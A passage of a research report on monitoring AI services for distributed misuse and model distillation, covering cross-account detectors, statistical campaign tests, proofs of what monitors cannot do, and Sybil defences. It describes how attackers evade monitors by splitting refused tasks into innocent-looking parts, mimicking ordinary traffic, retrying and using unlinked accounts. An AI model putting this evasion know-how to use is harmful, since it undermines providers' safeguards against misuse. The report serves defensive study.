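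Timing is another difficulty. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent runs, some of which contained a harmful task split into smaller requests. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attacker's goal was complete.

| Monitor, on split tasks | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First alarm at the right time |
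|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its purpose | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

All four had a false positive limit of 10%, which would allow a million false alarms on 10 million sessions. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Many were only slightly early, since allowing four extra messages raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early alarm may suit a provider that cannot take back its answers, but it also stops people whose next step would have been innocent. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs even when the agent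 refused at the first harmful step.

These runs were easier to detect than a real distributed campaign would be. Each contained the whole task, and a monitor that read one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90, so the individual steps must often have looked suspicious. Pramod and colleagues point out that if one agent divides the task among others, a monitor that reads each agent's run separately judges only one fragment at a time. They suggest monitoring the agent that gives the orders, but a provider can do so only if that agent runs on its service, and an operator can run it on a private computer instead.

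### Unrelated people who ask for similar things

A wider search also finds more unrelated users with similar questions. Liao and colleagues tested their search among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The top result came from the right task in 95.7% of searches. Adding five requests per search that were similar in meaning but had a different goal lowered this to 77.2%, a much larger drop than the 50,000 unrelated requests caused. For the fragments of harmful tasks, in a test that also added other complete tasks, the figure was 51% to 62%, depending on the embedding model.

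An attacker who wants to avoid attention asks for things that honest people also want, so a provider should expect some harmless requests to closely resemble the attacker's. Most of the harmless requests in the tests of the clustering monitor and TwinGate came from general collections of coding tasks, chats and instructions, so probably few of them resembled the attackers' requests this closely.

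Sun, Zhao and colleagues built a much harder test. They took 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole and split them into 365 functions that models will write separately. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions and ran each answer to check that it did the same job. They rotated which of the equivalent requests counted as the attacker's, to prevent a monitor from recognising an attacker's style. The test allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of the innocent requests for these functions and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

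Under these limits, adapted versions of the clustering monitor and TwinGate stopped no attacks. The clustering version distinguished requests for the 365 functions from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97. But once the researchers had removed a telltale phrase from innocent equivalents of the original attack requests, its AUC for telling the two apart was 0.50, the same as guessing, so it could not detect whether someone would use a requested function in an attack. With some other settings, TwinGate stayed within the 1% limit but refused 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic, compared with 0.2% in its own evaluation. A threshold chosen on one collection of requests may therefore fail badly on another.

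This result does not refute the earlier ones, because the limits were strict, the monitors were adaptations, and the researchers made the innocent requests as similar to the attacker's as they could. Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two kinds of test. Where it falls depends on how many honest users want the same components as an attacker, and no provider has published that figure. There may be few such users for a specialised exploit but thousands for a common programming function. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also prove limits on what any monitor can achieve when it cannot link the accounts.

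In another test, a component-counting program was told exactly which function each request would supply. With one shared record for the whole service, it could stop every attack, but only by refusing 22% of the innocent requests for those functions, because requests from unrelated users together completed the list. It refused no innocent requests when it kept a separate record for each group of linked accounts, but every attack that used a new identity for each request then succeeded.

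## Can a campaign be seen in the traffic as a whole before its accounts are known?

A provider can look for a campaign without first grouping accounts or requests, by comparing the traffic of a whole population of accounts with what it would expect if there were no campaign. Detection means showing that a campaign is present somewhere in the population, and identification means naming its accounts. Detection can succeed where identification fails, just as a stock count can show a shop that someone is stealing without showing who. A provider can't ban anyone from detection alone, but it can decide to search harder.

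### A few unusual accounts among a million

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed a statistical model that shows how large the gap between the two tasks is. Suppose a provider gives each of n accounts a score for how unusual it is, scaled so that honest accounts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If there is a campaign, a small fraction ε of the scores come from a normal distribution with the same spread but a higher mean, μ. The model expresses ε and μ through two other numbers, β and r:

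ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means that campaign accounts are rarer, and a larger r means that each of them stands out more.

If β is below 1/2 (more than 1,000 campaign accounts in a million), even a modest shift in their scores noticeably moves the average of all scores. Above 1/2, the average no longer helps, and detection depends on r. As the population grows, the best possible test makes almost no errors when r is above a sharp boundary, and no test does much better than guessing when r is below it.

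| Range of β | Campaign accounts in a million | Value of r needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1,000 down to about 32 | β − 1/2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | About 32 down to 1 | (1 − √(1 − β))² |

Identifying a campaign's accounts takes a stronger signal than detecting the campaign. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) places the boundary for identification at r = β, above which a provider could name nearly all the members with few mistakes. Naming every member without any mistakes takes a still larger r.

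With a million accounts and β = 0.7, about 63 accounts belong to the campaign. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the required shifts are

- for detection, r = 0.2 and μ = √(2 × 0.2 × 13.8) ≈ 2.35 standard deviations
- for identification, r = 0.7 and μ = √(2 × 0.7 × 13.8) ≈ 4.4 standard deviations.

If the shift is 2.35, a cutoff at 2.35 flags half the campaign, or about 32 accounts, along with about 9,400 honest ones. If the shift is 4.4, a cutoff at 4.4 also flags about 32 campaign accounts, but only about 5 honest ones.

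The boundaries describe the limit of very large populations, and a million accounts is too few to reach it. With a shift of 2.35, about 3 campaign accounts would score above 4. The provider would already expect about 32 honest accounts there, give or take 6, so it would not notice 3 more. With a shift of 3.5, about 10 campaign accounts would score above 4.5, where the provider would expect only 3 or 4 honest ones. That excess is clear, and most of the accounts above 4.5 would belong to the campaign, but the other 50 or so members would still be hidden among honest accounts. Donoho and Jin warn that a test may need an enormous population when the signal is close to the boundary.

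### Higher criticism

The cutoff of 4.5 works well in this example, but a provider doesn't know in advance how many campaign accounts there are or how unusual they look. Higher criticism is a test that tries every cutoff and keeps the most surprising result. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

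To apply it, the provider converts each score into a p-value, the probability that an honest account would score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

HC = maximum over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. The fraction i/n is the share of accounts with p-values at least that small, and p₍ᵢ₎ is also the share the provider would expect by chance. Dividing the excess, i/n − p₍ᵢ₎, by the square root expresses it in standard deviations. In the example with a shift of 3.5, the cutoff of 4.5 gives an excess of about 5.4 standard deviations.

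A single extreme account can make the higher criticism statistic very large. Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, where n is the number of scores (*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, 2015). In their simulations with 125,000 honest scores, this version of the statistic exceeded 3.3 only 5% of the time, and this threshold hardly changed with the number of scores.

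Higher criticism has the same detection boundary as an ideal test that is given ε and μ. A simpler test that uses only the highest score does equally well when β is at least 3/4, but it is worse at finding larger campaigns whose members each stand out less. For about 500 campaign accounts in a million, the boundary is a shift of 1.2 for higher criticism and 1.7 for the simpler test. A provider can also estimate how many accounts are involved before it can identify them. According to *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* (2007), such estimates become accurate in large populations wherever detection is possible.

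All this assumes that honest accounts' scores are independent, that the provider knows their distribution, and that each campaign account is at least slightly unusual on its own. Khilar, whose October 2026 study introduced the benign-coordination barrier, tried higher criticism on real chatbot traffic with simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each about as active as a typical user. The test caught at most 1% of the campaigns. It also raised false alarms in 7.5% of ordinary weeks, although its threshold was meant to allow them in only 1%. The campaign accounts were unusual only in what they had in common, which scoring each account separately doesn't capture.

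### Comparing current traffic with past traffic

The maximum mean discrepancy test, or MMD, ignores accounts altogether. It takes a window of traffic, meaning all the requests from some period, and compares their embeddings with those of past requests that the provider believes are benign. For m requests x from the window and n past requests y, it calculates

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

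The function k measures the similarity between two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the past traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If all three averages are 0.4, the result is 0. If the window's requests resemble each other more, with an average of 0.5, and the other two averages stay at 0.4, the result is 0.1.

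In June, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) turned this test into a detector for distillation in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They compared 1,000 pairs of benign samples and set the alarm level at the value that 95% of the results stayed below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. To score a new window of 1,500 requests, it averages the window's MMD² against 20 benign samples. With this alarm level, one would expect a false positive rate of about 5%, and with a single benign sample it was 5.3%. Averaging over 20 samples reduced chance variation and lowered the rate to 0.3%.

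The researchers tested 14 pairings of attack requests with normal requests. The attack requests came from four published methods for copying models, and the normal ones from sources such as film reviews, news articles and medical questions to ChatGPT.

| Share of attack requests in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection falls quickly when attack requests make up less than 10% of the window, because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of their share. At a 5% share, it is 1/400 of its value for attack requests alone. A larger window compensates by reducing chance variation. On five of the pairings, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 requests raised detection at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%. By the same reasoning, a 0.5% share would need a window about 100 times larger, or about 150,000 requests.

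A big provider receives that many requests very quickly, so window size alone isn't a problem. But a larger window doesn't reduce real changes in what honest people ask. If those changes shift the traffic as much as a 0.5% campaign would, the test can't distinguish the two, however many requests it has. The June experiments hardly tested this, because the normal requests in each pairing came from one fixed collection. Several pairings also compared attack requests built from Wikipedia text with normal requests that were film reviews, which should be easy to tell apart.

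### A test on real weeks of traffic

Khilar compared the June detector with new ones on about a million English messages from WildChat. The messages came from 98,331 anonymised network addresses over 56 weeks, and each counted as an account. Khilar added a campaign of 50 accounts and about 1,640 requests to a week's traffic and checked whether each detector raised an alarm.

Khilar's two-scale test first looks for a group of accounts whose requests differ from recent traffic in the same way. It then scores the group by comparing how concentrated its requests are on a broad topic with how many are near-duplicates. Both detectors used thresholds set from the previous eight weeks, with a target of false alarms in 1% of weeks.

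| Requests sent by the campaign | Two-scale test | June detector |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 93% | 60% |
| Generated coding tasks | 62% | 32% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real users' requests on one narrow topic | 12% | 27% |
| Random requests from real users | 1% | 1% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% |

The June detector's false alarm rate rose from 0.3% in its own evaluation to 11.6% here, because normal traffic changed from week to week. When Khilar set thresholds afterwards to give each test a 1% false alarm rate, the two-scale test caught 80% of the maths campaigns and the June detector caught 58%. Across all thresholds, however, the June detector did better on these campaigns, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.88. The main advantage of the two-scale test is therefore that a threshold set on past weeks still works the next week.

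The two-scale test is less reliable when campaign accounts also send ordinary requests. Khilar's later version, hollowed selection, compares the direction in which accounts depart from normal traffic and ignores how far they depart. An account that sends half maths questions and half ordinary requests departs less than one that sends only maths questions, but in the same direction. Khilar fixed all the settings and then ran both versions once on 17 later weeks of traffic. When half the requests were ordinary, hollowed selection caught 50% to 57% of campaigns and the two-scale test caught none. Hollowed selection also caught every campaign that sent only maths questions, with false alarms in 1.9% of cases.

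At a false alarm rate of 1.9%, a test that makes one decision a week raises about one false alarm a year, which is far more manageable than wrongly flagging 1% of all sessions. But these weeks contained only a few hundred active accounts. A service that tested a million accounts in groups of 250 would run 4,000 tests a week and get about 76 false alarms. Dividing the accounts would also spread the campaign across many groups. When Khilar put one campaign account in each small group, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

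When everyone is tested together, a campaign makes up a much smaller share of the accounts. In the tests on single weeks of traffic, the campaign's 50 accounts were between 14% and 50% of the population. To study smaller shares, Khilar pooled users from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000, where 50 accounts are 0.5%. The two-scale test caught every campaign at a share of 20% and none at 0.5%. Yet when Khilar gave it the right 50 accounts to score, they exceeded the threshold at every population size. The test missed campaigns at small shares because it kept picking other groups of accounts that moved together.

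In Donoho and Jin's model, a provider can detect a campaign without knowing any of its members, whereas this test has to find some of them first. A version that scored up to 20 candidate groups found all the undiluted campaigns at 0.5%, but only 17% of those in which half the requests were ordinary. Khilar set that version's threshold using the same populations it was tested on, which no provider could do. Thresholds set from past data gave a false alarm rate of 5% at best. Pooling different weeks also removes much of the coordination among honest users, so campaigns may be harder to detect in real populations of this size. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and well calibrated when the campaign's share was 2.5% or less. At a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign of 50 accounts would have a share of 0.05%.

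An alarm can still be a useful lead. When the two-scale test raised an alarm in single-week trials, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, though it flagged only 12% to 31% of the members. If a provider already knows 30% of a campaign's accounts from payment or device records, it can look for others that move in the same direction. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this method recovered at least 96% of the members, but only when Khilar supplied the campaign's size.

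### The price of evasion

An operator can try to avoid detection by sending requests that look more like everyone else's, but such requests may be less useful. Khilar's price of evasion is the share of the benefit that an operator gives up in order to stay undetected:

price = 1 − (gain from the undetected campaign / gain from a detectable campaign of the same size)

To measure the gain, Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on 400 school maths problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them.

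| Campaign of 3,000 requests | Gain in percentage points | Did it evade every detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 10.4 | No |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary requests | 7.6 | No |
| Maths questions reworded to resemble users' messages | 4.4 | Yes |
| Real users' requests, with maths over-represented | 2.2 | Yes |

The loss was therefore 58% for the reworded questions and 79% for the real requests. Liu and colleagues found a smaller trade-off in one test. When the attacker chose requests closer to normal traffic, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

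How much evasion reduces the gain from copying depends on what the model being trained can already do. A different small model, which already had some mathematical skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Evading detection by mixing in ordinary requests did not reduce its gain. The 58% figure is also uncertain, since it comes from one model, one subject and two training runs, and a gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems.

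A company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, may also be able to evade detection without giving anything up, because its customers send it useful, natural requests every day. Khilar's attacker ran short of such requests, but Khilar did not simulate an attacker who forwards customers' requests.

Forcing a campaign to give up much of its gain to stay hidden also protects the provider only if detection leads to quick action. A campaign of 1,640 maths questions a week set off the two-scale test in its first week, but by then the copied model had gained about 8.8 points, twice what the best undetected campaign gained from 3,000 requests. An operator who expects to keep the answers and open new accounts may therefore prefer getting caught to hiding. A stricter rule, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took about three weeks to detect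 the campaign, and by then the gain was 12.7 points.

### School terms, product launches and news

Normal traffic can change suddenly for innocent reasons. When school starts, thousands of pupils ask about the same subjects. A new coding feature attracts programmers, and an earthquake or an election can account for a large share of requests for days. If 5% of a day's requests concern an earthquake, they can raise MMD² as much as a campaign with a 5% share would, and the provider can't tell from the statistic which of the two caused the rise.

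Khilar measured the overall drift but did not separate its causes. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Honest users also became more coordinated. Khilar divided the strongest shared movement among accounts by the strongest that remained after shuffling requests between them, so a ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the original test weeks and 2.22 in the 17 later weeks.

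Hollowed selection subtracts the average movement of all accounts in a week, which should remove much of the effect of events that influence everyone. It helps less with school terms, because pupils, like the accounts in a campaign, move together while most other users don't. Khilar also proves a limit. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, independently of other traffic. A test with false alarm rate α then catches the campaign with probability at most α/π. For example, if a school class behaves this way in 20% of weeks, a test with 1% false alarms can catch at most 5% of such campaigns.

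A provider knows its own launch dates and can look up school terms, so it could compare the first week of term with the same week a year earlier. The comparison would help only if people still used the service in much the same way. News events aren't scheduled, so a provider can't prepare for them this way.

Updating the benign history often keeps it close to current traffic, but it also gives the provider time to absorb a campaign's requests into that history and treat them as normal. When attack requests made up 5% of the history in the June experiments, the detector flagged 62.7% of benign windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share. In Khilar's 17 later weeks, the detection rate of hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign had grown gradually during the calibration period. Keeping an old, clean history only partly solves this. In an earlier test with the two-scale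 method, it raised detection of such a campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

Khilar also simulated a test that doesn't depend on history. The provider slows a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work in those weeks. As with the randomly delayed answers in Khilar's dispatcher study, school terms and news can imitate this pattern only by chance. But the test took twelve weeks and slowed any honest accounts in the group. It also flagged a simulated honest team in 82% to 98% of runs, because the team's software moved work to its other accounts.

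## Can detection work if the accounts cannot be linked?

Every cross-account monitor needs a trace that an operator's accounts share, such as a payment card, a pattern of timing or a subject. An operator may avoid leaving one by splitting a task into parts that honest people also request and sending each part from a new, unconnected account. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved limits on what any monitor can do in this situation. The limits depend mostly on how honest users behave, and much less on how good the monitor is.

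### Who ends up with the answers

A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is a person or team that collects all the answers it receives in one place. An operator with fifty unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over fifty groups. A relay's account is one group that serves many coalitions, because the relay's customers don't share their answers with each other.

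A split task succeeds when one coalition, whether one person or several, holds the answers to all its parts, but the provider sees only the groups. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves, for its own model of such attacks, that a fully coordinated team can achieve exactly what a single attacker can. A defence that withstands a single attacker therefore also withstands a team, however well it coordinates.

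### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose three new accounts are used to get help with applying for the same advertised job. One is used to write a cover letter, another to practise interview answers, and the third to shorten a CV. The accounts could belong to three honest applicants competing for the job, or to one person who is applying under a false identity and combines the answers. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases.

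Any rule for allowing or refusing requests must give the same decisions in both worlds. The first request is the same in both, so the first decision is too (if the rule uses random numbers, suppose they are also the same). When the second request arrives, the history is still identical, including the first decision, so the second decision is the same, and likewise the third. If the rule allows all three requests, the impostor gets a complete application in one world, while in the other nobody does anything wrong. A rule that refuses everything prevents the fraud, but it also turns away the three honest applicants.

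Sun and colleagues imagine a provider that has the full record of past requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each answer would supply. Their argument still holds, because none of this reveals where the answers go. Further analysis of the same record doesn't help either, because embeddings, draft answers and the model's internal computations would also be identical in both worlds.

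The argument shows that both explanations are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If fifty new accounts request the fifty parts of a rare exploit within an hour, they could belong to fifty strangers, but this is very unlikely, so by Bayes' rule the record is still strong evidence of a campaign. To calculate what must be given up for protection, Sun and colleagues therefore add an assumption called role exchangeability, under which an attacker's request for a part looks exactly like an honest request for it, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

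### What protection costs honest users

If a provider cannot tell an attacker's request for one part of a task from an honest request for the same part, it must refuse both with the same probability. One missing part is enough to ruin the attacker's task, so the provider refuses the fewest honest requests by concentrating on the part that the fewest honest people want.

Suppose a task has four parts, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 honest users want them. By refusing everyone the least popular part, the provider stops the attack at a cost of 10 honest requests out of 100. If it does this half the time, it refuses 5 honest requests on average and the attack succeeds half the time. For one attempt per part, the lowest possible success rate is

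attack success = 1 − B/D

Here B is the average number of honest requests refused, and D is the number of honest requests for the least popular part. With several tasks, D is the sum of these numbers. If the provider may refuse only 1 honest request in 100, B is 1 and the attack succeeds at least 90% of the time. But if no honest user wants one of the parts, the provider can refuse that part to everyone without refusing any honest requests, and the limit no longer applies.

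### New and returning users

A provider can stop an attack while refusing far fewer honest requests if honest users return under identities it recognises. Suppose all 10 honest requests for the least popular part come from a company that has made similar requests for months, while the attacker uses an account created that day. The provider can refuse that part to new accounts and still serve the company. If the 10 requests came from 10 new accounts instead, the same rule would block all of them.

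Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for the 91 programming tasks in their benchmark, with one attempt per part. When the honest requests for each function came from one stable group, an ideal provider could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of honest requests. When every honest request came from a new identity, it had to refuse 17.5% of them to stop every attack, and if it could refuse only 1%, it could not reduce attack success below about 94%. In 800 random arrangements between the two extremes, the median attack success against a rule based on newness was 80% at the same 1% limit.

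A service that businesses pay for monthly may be close to the favourable extreme, and a free chatbot that works without an account may be close to the unfavourable one. An account's newness is useful only if attackers can't cheaply obtain accounts that already have a history.

### What retries change

An attacker whose request is refused can ask again. As a simplified example, suppose a task has four parts and the provider blocks each request 1% of the time, independently of the others. All four parts get through with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the attacker can retry each part once, a part fails only when both attempts are blocked, which happens 1 time in 10,000. The whole task succeeds with probability (1 − 0.01²)⁴, or about 99.96%.

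An ideal provider can do better by refusing consistently. With 4% probability, it could choose one part and refuse it to everyone, however often they ask. If honest users want the four parts equally often, this shuts out 1% of them on average. The table applies the formulas of Sun and colleagues to this example and assumes that honest users also retry.

| How the provider blocks | Attack success, one attempt per part | Attack success, two attempts per part |
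|---|---|---|
| Each request independently, 1% of the time | 96% | 99.96% |
| One part consistently, refusing at most 1% of honest requests | 96% | 98% |
| One part consistently, shutting out at most 1% of honest users | 96% | 96% |

If the limit applies to requests, an honest user who tries twice and fails twice uses up more of it, so the provider can apply its rule only about half as often. Retries make no difference if the limit applies to users.

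Sun and colleagues conclude that retries eliminate useful protection. In the favourable case where honest users return under stable identities, and with false blocks limited to 1% of requests, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. But part of this increase occurs because the limit applies per request, so it becomes stricter as people retry. With sixteen attempts, it allows the provider to shut out only about 0.06% of honest users.

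Consistency is hard to achieve. The provider has to recognise a reworded request as one for the same part, and an attacker who is refused today may try again next week, when the rule is off. Attackers can also learn from which requests get through. In simulations, attackers who adapted had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't. The provider can't learn from its decisions in the same way, because nobody tells it whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user. If every part has some version that occasionally gets through, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The provider can prevent this only by refusing every version of at least one part, no matter who asks.

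### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To compare real monitors with the ideal, Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on these 91 tasks and the 11,393 matched requests, which are innocent requests for the same functions. They again limited refusals to 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tuned the monitors on some families of tasks and tested them on others. The table shows the results with one attempt per part.

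| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Safety classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Language model that also sees descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
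| Language model that reads neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% |
| Counter that guesses which function each request supplies | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Counter told exactly which function each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |

Within both limits, the monitor with the running summary stopped about 2% of attacks, and the others stopped none. On 23 other tasks, from families not used to build the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded under every policy within the limits. Poorly chosen thresholds explain some of these failures. When the researchers chose thresholds with hindsight, the best monitor reduced attack success to 96% at the 1% limit, and to 60% when it could refuse 10% of matched requests.

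Retries made the results worse. When matched requests were most common, every policy within the limits let all attacks succeed by the second attempt. In a separate test to check that the benchmark could detect a working defence, the word-pattern classifier let only 9% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and the guessing counter let none succeed. A single retry raised both figures to about 99%.

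### How far the result reaches

The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. Four of its monitors relied on a small model with 2 billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so these monitors didn't read the question itself. The researchers later removed the passage and rescored the requests. None of the eight monitors then separated the attackers' original requests from the matched ones with an AUC above 0.55. This supports the assumption that the text doesn't distinguish the two, but it doesn't show how a stronger monitor would have performed.

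The success rates also apply only to tasks that attackers can split successfully. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 worked when an attacker's model split them and reassembled the answers with no defence in place. The other 229 failed because some of the answers, or the program assembled from them, did not work. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which tasks will work would succeed less often than the rates in the table.

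The number of honest users who want each part matters most, but the experiment can't measure it. Language models wrote the matched requests, between 10 and 53 for each function, so these counts reflect how many requests the researchers produced and kept rather than demand on a real service.

The refusal rate also looks much lower when measured against all honest traffic. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests were only 0.061% of honest traffic. On the 23 further tasks, the fully informed counter stopped every attack by refusing about 25% of matched requests, which would be less than 0.016% of honest traffic in that mix. That is below the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flag. Sun and colleagues reject this measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers a policy's measured refusal rate without sparing anyone it blocks. They are right that the burden falls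 on a small group, such as programmers who need a particular function. But a provider might accept that burden to prevent a sufficiently dangerous task, as long as the list of such tasks stays short. The harder problem is that no provider has a counter with exact information about what every request supplies.

### Why clustering can still work

The monitor built by Brown and colleagues caught most split hacking attacks in its tests. This is consistent with the proof because the two results concern different traffic. The parts of the hacking exercises had features in common that the harmless traffic rarely shared, so similar requests from several accounts were evidence of an attack. Matched requests are designed to remove that evidence. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor depends on repeated, related fragments and does not solve distributed misuse. Similar requests with other goals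 also made the search by Liao and colleagues much less accurate.

Sun, Li and colleagues argue that evading TwinGate becomes exponentially harder with each part of a task, because every new request has to stay far enough from all the earlier ones. If each earlier part ruled out half of the possible wordings, the fifth part would take about 16 tries on average, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who uses a program. The argument doesn't account for the honest users whom the same rule would refuse, so it is compatible with the later proof.

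The amount of traffic a campaign needs matters too. If a campaign's requests differ even slightly from ordinary ones, the evidence accumulates over time. Khilar uses a standard result on repeated testing to estimate how long detection takes:

weeks needed ≈ ln(1/α) / δ

Here α is the false alarm rate and δ measures how much a week of the campaign's traffic differs from ordinary traffic. With α at 1% and δ at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and halving δ doubles the time.

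Khilar also estimates how much a campaign could gain without being detected. Over twelve weeks, a simulated campaign would send 19,680 requests. If these were ordinary requests, about 291 would be the maths questions the campaign wants. The campaign could include only about 51 more before a monitor that already knew which accounts to watch could detect it. This limit would seriously restrict distillation, which needs thousands of useful answers, but would hardly affect a task with four parts. Both kinds of campaign could include more of the requests they want if the monitor didn't know which accounts to watch.

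### Evidence outside the proof

The proof covers everything a provider can calculate from its record of requests, but not evidence from elsewhere. Reliable identity checks could show that several accounts have one owner, and would make it easier to recognise honest customers who return. The proof also assumes that attackers can create new identities and retry at no cost, so a real cost for new accounts would make both harder.

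A provider can also control how people use the answers. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, permissions limited to a particular purpose, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code. If an agent has to assemble and run a program in the provider's own sandbox, the provider can inspect the finished program instead of guessing from its parts. Sandboxes don't help when the answers are text or code that an operator can copy and combine on a private computer. Permissions can still help then, because if the honest users who need a sensitive function have approval to use it, the provider can refuse it to everyone else and block few honest users.

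The proof also does not cover evidence about what happened afterwards. For example, the comments that OpenAI found on X showed how one influence campaign had used ChatGPT's answers. Such evidence usually arrives too late to stop the first use, but it can justify a wider investigation.

Finally, a provider can create new evidence by intervening, as Khilar did with random delays. If one program runs all three job applicants' accounts, delaying an answer on one account can hold up the next request from another. The record then differs from the one that three separately run accounts would produce. This test can show that accounts share software, but not whether anyone combines the answers.

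## How can a provider make it costly to hold many accounts?

The proof by Sun and colleagues assumes that attackers can open new accounts for free, which a provider can try to prevent. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many by creating multiple identities. Sybil resistance means making extra identities impossible, scarce or costly. A perfect defence would limit each person to one account, but most defences in use only raise the price of an extra account, sometimes by a few cents.

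### What Douceur proved

The theory dates from 2002 and concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work with nobody in charge. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single one can destroy it, but this offers no protection if one operator runs all of them under different names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two names belong to different machines if it knows the others only through their messages.

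Without a trusted authority, the computer can test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for. A test might be a puzzle that one machine can't solve for two names within the time limit. Douceur proved four results about these methods:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the tests under ρ names (rounded down).
- If the tests take place one after another, an attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of names.
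- If q vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, q colluding attackers can vouch for any number of invented participants.
- If c honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can get c/q names accepted (rounded down).

Any puzzle that a cheap phone can solve lets someone with 1,000 times its computing power pose as 1,000 phones. If a system has 1,000 honest participants and accepts any name that 10 of them vouch for, the owner of one cheap phone could show a different name to each group of ten and get 100 names accepted.

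These methods therefore work only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

An AI provider is in a better position because it decides who gets an account, but it still has to work out whether two applicants are the same person. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The survey adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each applicant receives only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, and find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. Providers mostly rely on checks already made by phone companies, banks and governments.

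Providers can also charge a fee for each account. Money spent on one account can't be spent on another, whereas a computer that has solved one puzzle can be reused to solve the next. Each additional account therefore adds to the operator's costs, although a fee doesn't limit how many accounts a rich operator can buy.

### Friends as evidence

Later researchers improved on simple vouching by using a social graph, a map of who is connected to whom. An attacker can easily create thousands of fake accounts and link them to each other, but has to persuade a real person to accept each link outside the group. A large group of fake accounts therefore usually has few links to everyone else.

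SybilGuard, published in 2006, uses this bottleneck. Each account traces a fixed-length route from friend to friend, and an honest user accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross. Because few links lead out of the fake region, few of its routes can reach honest users. If routes are w steps long, the attacker can get about w fakes accepted for each link to an honest person. With a w of 2,000 and five people tricked into one link each, up to about 10,000 fakes could still get in.

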